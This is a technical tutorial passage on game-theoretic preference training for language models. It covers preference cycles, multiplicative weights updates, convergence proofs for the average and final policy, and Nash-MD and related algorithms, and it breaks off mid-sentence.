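# Multiplicative weights updates for finding a Nash equilibrium in preference-based language model training

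## Preferences as a two-player game

In preference-based training, developers adjust a language model to give the responses people prefer. The usual method turns people's comparisons into a score for each response and trains the model to score highly. A smaller family of methods, developed from 2023 onwards, treats the task as a game between two language models, in which each earns its payoff by giving the response people prefer. The goal is to find the game's Nash equilibrium, a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Many of these methods approach it with multiplicative weights, a rule from game theory that raises the probability of winning responses and lowers the probability of losing ones in each round. The theorems about this rule mostly concern exact updates over many rounds. Developers can run only a few approximate rounds on a real language model, so it is unclear how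 much of the theory applies.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. This distribution over responses is the model's policy. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers before preference training, and the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, μ.

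An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new date; the other advises the student to plead busyness and let the professor deal with it. Training generates far more responses than people can compare, so developers fit a second model, a judge, to the comparisons they have. In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a reward model that takes one response and returns a score r(y). Game-based methods often use a judge that takes both responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024)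 suggests starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refining it on human data.

Training raises the policy's expected score but charges it for leaving the reference policy. The charge is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / μ(y) ), summed over the responses to a prompt.

It is zero when the two policies match. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the new policy splits 90 to 10, it comes to about 0.37. Part of the reason for the charge is that the judge tends to be more accurate on responses like those it learned from, which often came from the reference policy. RLHF maximises the expected score minus β times the divergence, and the exact solution has a simple form:

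π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( r(y) / β ),

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". When β is small, a slight difference in score moves a lot of probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the pairs, but its loss relies on the same assumption about scores.

### What a score cannot express

That assumption concerns the preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ for the prompt x. With the prompt fixed, x can be dropped from the notation. The function only has to satisfy the condition that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, so a response compared with itself gets one half.

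The Bradley–Terry model adds that every response has a score and that the difference of two scores fixes the probability:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Under the model, the log-odds that A beats B equal r(A) − r(B), so log-odds add up along a chain. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model fixes the share who prefer A to C at 69%. The model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above one half, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

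A population can produce such a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three responses, from best to worst, as y3, y1, y2; y2, y3, y1; and y1, y2, y3. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. How often real preferences form cycles is an empirical question.

Developers can still fit scores to such data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison data. Voting theory calls this the Borda rule. The result follows because, at the minimum of the loss, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response equals its actual average win rate, and the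 predicted rate rises with the score. In the three-person cycle, with all pairs equally common, every response has the same average win rate, so the fitted scores are equal and predict a 50% chance of winning in each comparison, although the actual split is always two to one.

### The game and its solution

The preference game uses P directly. One player picks a policy π and the other picks a policy π′. The first player's payoff is the probability that its response wins. This win rate, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over responses y from π and y′ from π′. The second player's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so the payoffs sum to one.

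Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent picks. The rules are the same for both players, so the second player can also guarantee v. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the two guaranteed win rates sum to one, so 2v = 1 and the value of the game is one half.

If both players use a policy π* that guarantees one half, each gets exactly one half, and a player who switches to another policy gets at most one half. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use this symmetry to prove that one policy learning against itself can find the equilibrium, so there is no need to keep a second model in memory and train it as an opponent. An equilibrium always exists if policies may randomise.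 It need not be unique, although Halpern and colleagues note that several equilibria arise only in degenerate cases such as exact ties.

To say how far a policy is from equilibrium, theorists use the duality gap. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define it for a pair of policies as the best win rate any rival achieves against one of them, minus the worst win rate the other can suffer. With the same policy in both places this becomes

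gap(π) = 2 · max P(π′ ≻ π) − 1, with the maximum over all rivals π′.

The duality gap is twice the largest margin above one half by which any rival beats the policy. A policy that loses 60% of the time to its strongest rival has a gap of 0.2, and the gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. The gap is easy to compute for a small table of responses, because the strongest rival can always be a single response. For a language model, the search would have to cover every possible text, and experimenters can only try the rivals they have. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) treats a small duality gap as the goal of learning in this setting, and notes that most existing analyses assume the preference game is fixed and known. In practice, experimenters use a learned judge in place of P.

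Munos and colleagues also carry the KL charge over to the game. In their regularised game the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At that point the policy is the best reply to itself, so it satisfies π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ ). This is the RLHF solution with a win rate where the score used to be. But the win rate depends on the policy being solved for, and so the formula does not hand over the answer in one step. The game without the penalty is the original game, and its equilibrium can be quite a different policy.

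### Three responses and three types of people

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two objectives with a population of three types. Each type has one firm preference and otherwise chooses by coin flip. A small number ε sets how common the types are.

| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y2 over y1 |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y1 over y3 |
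| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y3 over y2 |

Averaged over people, preferences form a cycle when ε is small, because y2 beats y1 with probability 2/3 − ε/2, and y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2, each with probability 2/3 + ε/4.

At an equilibrium that uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time against the mixture, so its expected losses and gains cancel. For y1 this means p2(1/6 − ε/2) = p3(1/6 + ε/4), where p1, p2 and p3 are the equilibrium probabilities and the brackets hold the margins above one half. The condition for y3 gives p1 = p2. Since the probabilities sum to one,

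p1 = 1/3 + ε/2, p2 = 1/3 + ε/2, p3 = 1/3 − ε.

Unlike the equilibrium, the policy that maximises reward can change completely when preferences change slightly. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the average win rates are 1/2 + ε/4 for y1, 1/2 − ε/4 for y2 and 1/2 for y3. When ε is positive, y1 scores highest, so the reward-maximising policy always gives y1; when ε is negative, it always gives y2. The equilibrium at ε = 0.01 is roughly 34%, 34% and 32%, and moving to ε = −0.01 changes no response's probability by more than two percentage points. The reward-maximising policy is also easy to beat, since at ε = 0.01 it loses about 66% of the time to a policy that always gives y2, a duality gap of 0.32.

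The composition of the data can cause the same abrupt shift. If ε is zero, the types are equally common. But if y3 also appears in the comparisons twice as often as each of the others, then y1, which beats y3, has the highest average win rate, and reward maximisation selects it. The equilibrium stays at one third each, provided the judge has learned the pairwise probabilities correctly.

The switch is this abrupt only when the KL penalty is negligible. Near ε = 0, the fitted scores of y1 and y2 differ by about 2ε. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, RLHF would multiply the reference policy's odds of y1 against y2 by about 1.2, which is too small a change to collapse the policy onto one response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) concede in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a penalty lessens the problem, but argue that it does so by keeping the model close to a starting point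 that may itself be poorly aligned.

Munos and colleagues see the near-even mixture as better aligned with the diversity of the population. That seems fair for small ε, but the equilibrium does not represent types in proportion to their numbers. As type 1 becomes rarer, y2, the response it favours, gains probability, while y3, about which it has no opinion, loses probability. This happens because each response's weight depends on how far the preference between the other two is from even. At ε = 1/3 type 1 is gone, and the formula splits the probability evenly between y1 and y2, even though nobody left firmly prefers y2 to anything. Always answering y1 is then also an equilibrium, because y1 ties with y2 and beats y3, so this is one of the degenerate cases with more than one solution.

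### When the two objectives agree

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and one response, y*, has the highest score, then reward maximisation without a penalty and the equilibrium of the original game both always give y*. In the game, y* beats every other response with probability above one half, so it also beats any policy that sometimes gives another response, and no such policy can be an equilibrium.

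If the reward scores don't fit the preferences, the equilibrium and the reward model can favour different options, even when one option beats every other and the majority preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, so the equilibrium is always blue. But red has seven pairwise wins across the five rankings and blue has six, so a reward model ranks red first.

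Munos and colleagues add that even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the policy with the highest expected score can lose to another policy if the set of allowed policies is restricted. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 have scores 0, log 9 and log 2. Without restrictions, always answering y2 is best by both expected score and win probability. Now allow only policies that give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2. The highest expected score, log 9 / 3 ≈ 0.73, comes from answering y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third. Always answering y3 scores only log 2 ≈ 0.69, but it beats that mixture with probability 50/99, about half a percentage point above even. The two standards can disagree because increasing a response's score always raises the average, while its probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1. Policies are normally restricted in practice, since a neural network cannot represent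 every distribution, and Munos and colleagues observe that a strong KL penalty can act as a similar soft restriction.

### Where the idea came from

Germain Kreweras proposed this solution in 1965 as a way to settle votes in which majority preferences form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s under the name "maximal lotteries". It entered machine learning through web search, where a user's choice between two rankings is more reliable than an absolute rating. In the dueling bandit problem, which formalises that setting, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Earlier work mostly assumed that one option beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and aimed for a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, which they named the von Neumann winner.

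Wang, Liu and Jin introduced the von Neumann winner to RLHF theory in June 2023. That December, Munos and colleagues named the approach Nash learning from human feedback and applied it to a language model, using an algorithm based on mirror descent for the regularised game. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) worked on the original, unregularised game, using the multiplicative weights method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed for repeated games in 1999.

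## The multiplicative weights update and the proof for its average

In each round of the multiplicative weights method, the current policy plays against itself. One line of algebra about the resulting update proves that the average of all the policies approaches an equilibrium. It also shows that the newest policy can move away from equilibrium in games with cycles.

### The rule

Let π_t be the policy in round t, and let P(y ≻ π_t) be the win rate of response y against it, meaning the chance that y beats a response drawn from π_t. The multiplicative weights update is

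π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) / Z_t,

where η > 0 is the learning rate and Z_t is the normalising factor, the sum of π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) over all responses. The prompt stays fixed here, as before. A language model would have to make this change for every prompt at once.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

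Each response's log-probability rises by η times its win rate and falls by log Z_t, which is the same for every response, so only differences between win rates matter. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this additive form for a closely related rule. It adds win rates minus one half to the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities.

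The update is also a case of mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a linearised objective while penalising distance from the current point. In the form that Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, gives for a general distance, with KL divergence filled in, the next policy is the one that maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

With the opponent fixed at π_t, the win rate is linear in π, so this step involves no approximation. The problem has the same form as RLHF, with the win rate as the score, π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as β, so the RLHF solution gives the update. We can also check this directly, because the expression to be maximised equals ( log Z_t − KL(π, π_{t+1}) ) / η, which is largest when π is π_{t+1}.

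With squared Euclidean distance instead, mirror descent becomes gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves. A step can then make some of them negative, and the learner has to project the result back onto the valid distributions. Chen and colleagues rule out a method of this kind for neural networks because of that projection. Multiplicative weights avoids the projection because multiplying a positive number by an exponential keeps it positive.

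The penalty here is for leaving the previous round's policy, whereas RLHF charges for leaving a fixed reference. It limits the size of each step but does not tie the policy to its starting point. Adding up the steps makes this clear. After T rounds,

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) exp( ηT · P(y ≻ π̄_T) ),

where π̄_T is the average policy, the equal mixture of π_1 to π_T. As ηT grows, the starting probabilities matter less and less, except that a response with probability zero at the start keeps it forever.

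### One round by hand

For example, three responses might form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. The starting policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and η is 1. A wins 50% of the time against itself, 70% against B and 30% against C, so its win rate against the starting policy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.52.

| Response | Old probability | Win rate | exp(win rate) | Product | New probability |
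|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.682 | 0.841 | 0.510 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.44 | 1.553 | 0.466 | 0.282 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 1.716 | 0.343 | 0.208 |

Dividing each product by their sum, Z_t ≈ 1.650, gives the last column. C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common response. B has the lowest because it loses to A.

The equilibrium of this game gives each response a probability of one third. The update moved A and B away from that value, raising A from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowering B from 0.30 to 0.28, and moved C slightly toward it. The duality gap, which is twice the best rival's margin over 50%, grew from 0.08 to about 0.091, because always answering C won 54% of the time before the update and about 54.5% after it.

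### From horse races to self-play

Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced the rule as Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They generalised an earlier algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth for combining predictions. In their opening example, a gambler splits a fixed stake among friends who bet for the gambler, hoping to finish the season almost as well off as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet. After each race, the gambler multiplies each friend's weight by β^loss, for some β between 0 and 1. Setting β = e^−η and counting the loss as one minus the win rate gives the update above.

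Regret is the gambler's total loss minus the total loss of the best single friend. Freund and Schapire proved that with N friends and T rounds, the regret per round falls at the rate √(ln N / T). The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so an adversary may even choose them after seeing how the gambler has split the stake.

An opponent in a game is one such adversary, so the result also applies to games. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) had the algorithm play against an opponent who always picks the most damaging reply. They showed that the players' average strategies approximately solve the game, which also gave a short new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Their journal article *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) analyses the algorithm using KL divergence.

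These results concern a learner and a separate opponent. To show that one learner is enough in a preference game, Swamy and colleagues imagine two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same policy. Preferences are antisymmetric, meaning that one player's margin above one half is the other's margin below it, so each copy has the same win rates against the other. The copies therefore make the same update in every round and stay identical, which makes one of them redundant.

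The argument works for any algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero, including gradient descent. For language models, where each prompt gets one complete response, Swamy and colleagues' algorithm simplifies to the update above.

### The proof for the average policy

The proof tracks the KL divergence from an arbitrary fixed policy π to the current policy. Substituting the update into the definition of the divergence gives

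KL(π, π_{t+1}) − KL(π, π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π ≻ π_t).

If π wins often against π_t, the right-hand side is negative and the update moves towards π. How often is enough depends on log Z_t. Since Z_t is the average of exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) over responses drawn from π_t, the exponents are win rates between 0 and 1, scaled by η. The win rates average exactly one half, because a policy wins half its games against itself. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then gives

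log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.

Now add the identity over rounds 1 to T. The divergences on the left cancel except for the first and the last, and the last cannot be negative. On the right, the win rates of π against π_1, …, π_T add up to T times its win rate against the average policy, because a win rate is linear in the opponent. Rearranging gives

P(π ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π, π_1) / (ηT) + η/8.

This holds for every rival π, including the strongest. If the start is uniform over N responses, KL(π, π_1) is at most ln N. A large learning rate shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the two balance at η = √(8 ln N / T). The duality gap, twice the margin, is then at most

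√(2 ln N / T).

For N = 1,000 and a target gap of 0.02, meaning that no rival wins more than 51% of the time, this requires about 34,500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.04. Halving the target quadruples the number of rounds. After three rounds the bound is about 2.1, which is uninformative because no policy can have a gap above 1. The bound first drops below 1 at round 14.

The learning rate has to suit the length of the run. If η stays fixed while T grows, the first term vanishes but the second still allows a gap of η/4, so at η = 1 a rival could still win 62.5% of the time. Cheung points out in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that the classical theorem assumes the number of rounds is known in advance and chooses the learning rate to match.

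These figures are worst cases, and the actual gap can be much smaller. In the hand-worked round, log Z_t exceeds η/2 by about 0.0008, while Hoeffding's lemma allows up to 0.125. Part of the slack comes from assuming that win rates could range from 0 to 1. If no response is preferred to another more than 70% of the time, win rates span at most 0.4, and the same proof requires about 5,500 rounds instead of 34,500. The example's starting policy has a gap of 0.08 before any training, but the general bound guarantees a gap that small only after about 500 rounds.

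Swamy and colleagues also give a faster rate when one option beats every other by more than some margin and no two of the others differ by more than that margin. The average policy's gap then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. But this bound grows in proportion to the number of options, while the general bound grows with the square root of that number's logarithm. When every possible text is an option, the faster rate would help only in extremely long runs.

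### The theorem for a language model

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), trains a network to imitate the update by regression. They prove that with η proportional to 1/√T, the average policy's duality gap is of order 1/√T. They derive this from Freund and Schapire's 1999 theorem by using the learner's current policy as the opponent in each round.

The theorem assumes that the regression is "realizable", which in the proof means that each round's training produces the exact update. That requires a network flexible enough to represent the new policy, an inner loop of gradient steps that finds it, and exact win rates. In practice, the algorithm estimates each win rate from a few sampled responses. Wu and colleagues list among their limitations the assumptions that the model is expressive enough and that the data covers the input space well.

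The starting policy also matters much more for text than for a table of 1,000 options. A language model gives every token some probability, so every response of limited length has a positive probability and KL(π, π_1) is finite. Wu and colleagues bound it by the largest value of |log π_1(y)| over all responses, which they call "a (large) constant", and the order-of-1/√T notation omits it. As a rough example, suppose a rival always gives the same 200-token response, and the starting model assigns each of its tokens a probability of one half. The divergence is 200 ln 2, or about 139, compared with 6.9 for the uniform start with 1,000 options. To guarantee that this rival wins no more than 51% of the time, the bound requires about 690,000 rounds, and it requires more for the many responses that are far less likely.

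The experiments also used a much larger learning rate than the theorem assumes, with Wu and colleagues reporting η of about 1,000. Under the exact update at that rate, a lead of one percentage point in win rate multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A single exact round would put nearly all the probability on the responses with the highest win rates. The theorem uses small steps to prevent this, because a policy that jumps to the best reply to its last version can jump again in the next round. The 1/√T guarantee therefore does not apply to the network trained in those experiments.

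### Why the final policy moves away

The identity behind the proof also describes the final policy. Suppose the game has an equilibrium π* that gives every response positive probability. No response can beat π* more than half the time. If some response won less than half, the average over π* would fall below one half, which is impossible because π* ties with itself. So every response ties with π*, and π* wins exactly half the time against any policy at all. Putting π* in place of π gives

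KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = log Z_t − η/2.

The right-hand side is never negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. It is zero only if all responses have the same win rate against π_t, and then π_t is an equilibrium. From any other starting point that gives every response some probability, the divergence rises in every round. In the hand-worked round, it rises from 0.0702 to 0.0710. For small η, the rise is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, and that variance is 0.0016 in this round.

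Over many rounds the policy spirals outwards. When A is common, C gains because it beats A. Once C is common, B gains, and then A again. Close to the uniform policy the update is nearly linear, and we can calculate that at η = 1 one lap takes about 55 rounds and increases the distance from the uniform policy by about 44%. At η = 0.1 a lap takes about ten times as long and increases the distance by about 4%. A smaller learning rate therefore slows the drift but does not reverse it. Three rounds at η = 1 cover only about a twentieth of a lap, which is too little to reveal the cycle or average it out.

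The theorem for the average still holds despite this outward drift, because the policy circles the equilibrium and its errors in opposite directions cancel in the mixture. The formula for the final policy, π_{T+1}, multiplies the win rates against the average policy by ηT. The differences between these win rates can shrink towards zero while ηT grows just as fast, so their product need not converge.

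Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that, in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, the divergence from that equilibrium never falls and play moves towards the boundary, where some option has probability zero. The result still holds if the players use different or decreasing learning rates, and if they replace the KL penalty with any of several other regularisers. They note that this contrasts sharply with the common description of the algorithm as "converging to equilibrium".

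Cheung proved the result independently for constant learning rates and traced it to the discrete steps. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) recounts that in the continuous-time version of the rule, the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, policies circle such an equilibrium at a constant KL divergence. Each discrete step overshoots this curve slightly, and the overshoots accumulate however small the steps are. Cheung also showed that when a two-player game has a single equilibrium that uses every option and the learning rate is small enough, at least two of the probabilities forever alternate between falling arbitrarily close to zero and recovering to above a fixed level.

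The recovery relies on exact arithmetic. A language model learns from responses it has sampled, and a response whose probability has fallen to a billionth will in practice never be sampled, so the model would get no direct evidence that it now wins. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who update on sampled play and finds that their behaviour concentrates around deterministic strategies, whereas the equilibrium of a game like rock-paper-scissors is mixed. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds that the exact rule also leaves any reasonable range around the equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games. However, preference games are antisymmetric, so they form a measure-zero subset of zero-sum games, and a theorem about almost all games may not hold for any of them. The KL identity applies to preference games directly.

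Swamy and colleagues saw the cycling when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to move on a plane. The preferences over directions formed a cycle, with each direction losing to the ones just ahead of it. During training, the robot's destination repeatedly moved around in full circles. Averaged over the run, the destinations formed a ring, which is roughly the equilibrium one would expect from the game's symmetry.

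### When one response beats all the others

If a single response y* beats every other, the equilibrium is to always give y*, and the final policy can converge. In the simplest example, there are two responses and one beats the other 70% of the time. The better response's win rate is 0.2 higher whatever the current policy, so its log-odds rise by 0.2η per round. If both responses start at 50% and η = 1, the better one's probability reaches about 65% after three rounds and 99% after 23.

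The same reasoning covers any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model with a single highest-scoring response. In that case, y* does better than every other response against any opponent, so its log-odds against each alternative rise by at least a fixed amount in every round. The total probability of the other responses therefore shrinks exponentially at any learning rate.

Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the responses below y* may still form cycles, and a large step can temporarily favour one of them over y*. The KL identity shows that a small enough learning rate η prevents this. Let m be the smallest margin above one half by which y* beats another response, and let q be the current policy's total probability on all responses other than y*. Then y* wins at least 1/2 + mq of the time. The variance of the win rates is at most 5q/16, so for η up to 2, log Z_t is below η/2 + 5η²q/16.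 The divergence from the equilibrium therefore changes by at most ηq(5η/16 − m) per round. It falls whenever η is less than 3.2m, and since it cannot fall below zero, q must go to zero. If m is 0.2, any learning rate below 0.64 is small enough.

For games between these extremes, Bailey and Piliouras show that play converges to the smallest set of responses that contains all the equilibria. If that set has only one response, the final policy reaches the equilibrium. If it has several, the probabilities of the responses outside the set go to zero, and the policy then drifts away from equilibrium among those that remain.

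This in-between case seems the most relevant to language models. An equilibrium could use every possible text only if gibberish tied with a good answer. More plausibly, nearly all texts lose to a small group of good responses, so the early rounds of training mostly remove bad ones and bring the policy closer to equilibrium. Any cycling would come later, only among the good responses, and only for prompts where the preferences between them form a cycle.

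### The cost of using the average

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a learner that knows in advance how many rounds it will run has a trivial workaround for the final policy's failure. It can play every round but the last as usual and then output the average. This takes almost no extra work for a small table of probabilities.

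Using the average policy is much harder with neural networks. The average is a mixture of distributions over whole responses, and averaging the networks' weights generally gives a different policy. To use the mixture exactly, a developer has to keep every round's model, pick one at random for each request, and have it write the whole response. At two bytes per parameter, the seven-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned takes about 14 gigabytes, so 34,500 copies would take about 480 terabytes. Chen and colleagues cite this "enormous storage and computation overhead" as a reason to require guarantees for the final policy. They list both plain mirror descent and SPPO among the methods whose guarantee covers only the average. A developer could instead train one new network to imitate the mixture, but this would add an error that the theorem doesn't account for.

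Three rounds produce only three models, which are easy to store. But the theorem guarantees nothing after so few rounds, so there is little theoretical reason to deploy the mixture.

In practice, developers pick a single model. The theoretical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the full mixture, while the practical version returns the single round's policy that does best on validation data. Wu and colleagues evaluate the model from each round separately. The theorem for the average doesn't cover a policy from a single round, because a good average can consist entirely of bad policies. In the 70% cycle, the policy that always answers A, the one that always answers B and the one that always answers C each lose 70% of the time to some rival, which gives each a duality gap of 0.4, yet their equal mixture is the exact equilibrium.

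## Proofs for the final policy when a fixed reference is kept

In games with cycles, the multiplicative weights policy spirals away from equilibrium and only its average converges. Penalising both players for moving away from a fixed reference policy fixes this, and several theorems show that the final policy, the one a developer would deploy, then converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. However, that policy can still lose to other policies in the original game.

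### Why there is only one equilibrium

In the regularised game, each player pays the other τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy μ. The single equilibrium that Munos and colleagues proved to exist is the policy that is the best reply to itself:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / τ ).

To see why there cannot be two such policies, suppose π and π′ both satisfy this condition. Taking logarithms and subtracting, log π(y) − log π′(y) equals ( P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π′) ) / τ plus a constant. Now multiply both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and add over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π, π′) + KL(π′, π). The right side becomes

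( P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π′) − P(π′ ≻ π) + P(π′ ≻ π′) ) / τ,

which is zero, because a policy ties with itself and the two middle win rates sum to one. Both divergences must then be zero, so the two policies are the same.

The equilibrium π* must also be fairly close to the reference μ. A player who switched from π* to μ would avoid the penalty τ KL(π*, μ) and lose at most one half in win rate. Switching cannot improve a player's payoff at an equilibrium, so the penalty is at most one half. KL(π*, μ) is therefore at most 1/(2τ), or 5 at τ = 0.1, however many responses there are. Training starts at the reference, so at this τ it starts within 5 of its target. For text, the proof for the average policy had to allow for a divergence of 139 from a rival that always gives one particular 200-token response.

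### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, begins each round by mixing the current policy with the reference:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them. The algorithm then finds each response's win rate against the mixture and takes a multiplicative weights step from it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ m_t) ).

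In the earlier three-response cycle, each response beats the next 70% of the time and the policy starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a uniform reference, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, mixing the policy with the reference gives 0.483, 0.305 and 0.212, and the step then gives 0.492, 0.289 and 0.219. The equilibrium gives each response probability one third, and the divergence from it falls from 0.070 to 0.058. Without the penalty, it rose to 0.071.

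The proof that this continues reuses the identity behind the theorem for the average. For the multiplicative step, that identity and Hoeffding's lemma give

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*, m_t) − η( P(π* ≻ m_t) − 1/2 ) + η²/8.

For the mixing step, the definition of a geometric mixture gives

KL(π*, m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + ητ( KL(π*, μ) − KL(m_t, μ) ).

When we combine the two, the win rate and the divergences from μ add up to −η times the margin by which π* beats m_t in the regularised game. An equilibrium policy never loses, so that margin is at least zero and we can drop it. Munos and colleagues state the result with a larger constant in the last term:

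KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The first term is the pull towards equilibrium, which removes a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence in each round. The second allows for overshooting. With a constant learning rate, the two balance at a divergence of 2η/τ, and the inequality guarantees no further progress. Munos and colleagues therefore lower the rate over time, setting η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), and obtain

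KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ²(T+1) ).

At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds, during which the learning rate falls from about 7 to 0.00025. Even at a divergence of 0.01, the policy's win rate against some rival could differ from the equilibrium's by up to seven percentage points.

The figure of 80,000 rounds is partly due to the constant. Using η²/8 instead of 2η² divides the bound by 16, which reduces the figure to 5,000. Neither bound is useful for a short run. After three rounds, the published bound is 200 and the tighter one is 12.5, but we already knew that the divergence was at most 5 before training began.

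The theorem suits language models in two ways. Its constant doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how rare some of them are under the reference. The algorithm also needs only the current policy and the reference, so a developer doesn't have to store old models.

### One update under several names

Nash-MD differs in one detail from ordinary mirror descent on the same game. Mirror descent linearises the whole regularised payoff, penalty included, and Munos and colleagues show that the resulting step starts from the same geometric mixture but plays against the current policy:

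π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ).

At least three other methods use this update. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to preferences over whole conversations and proves that the final policy converges. According to Munos and colleagues, however, the speed of convergence depends on the smallest non-zero probability that the reference gives to any response. That probability is extremely small for text.

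Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove a rate without that dependence. Their method, INPO, comes with two guarantees. The average policy's duality gap in the regularised game is of order 1/√T, and the final policy satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C² / ( τ²(T+1) ), with C = max(Bτ, 1).

B is a bound on |log( π(y) / μ(y) )| for every policy that can arise in training. Zhang and colleagues assume that such a bound exists, and exact updates that start at the reference always satisfy this assumption with B = 1/τ. Each round multiplies the existing log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds differences in win rate of at most η, so their absolute values never exceed 1/τ. With this B, C is 1 and the bound is four times Nash-MD's, or 320,000 rounds in the same example. A network trained by gradient steps could break the assumption, because approximate training does not enforce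 it.

The third method is older and comes from research on games such as poker. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call it magnetic mirror descent, with the reference as the "magnet". Each step linearises the win rate but keeps the penalty exact, so in a preference game the next policy maximises

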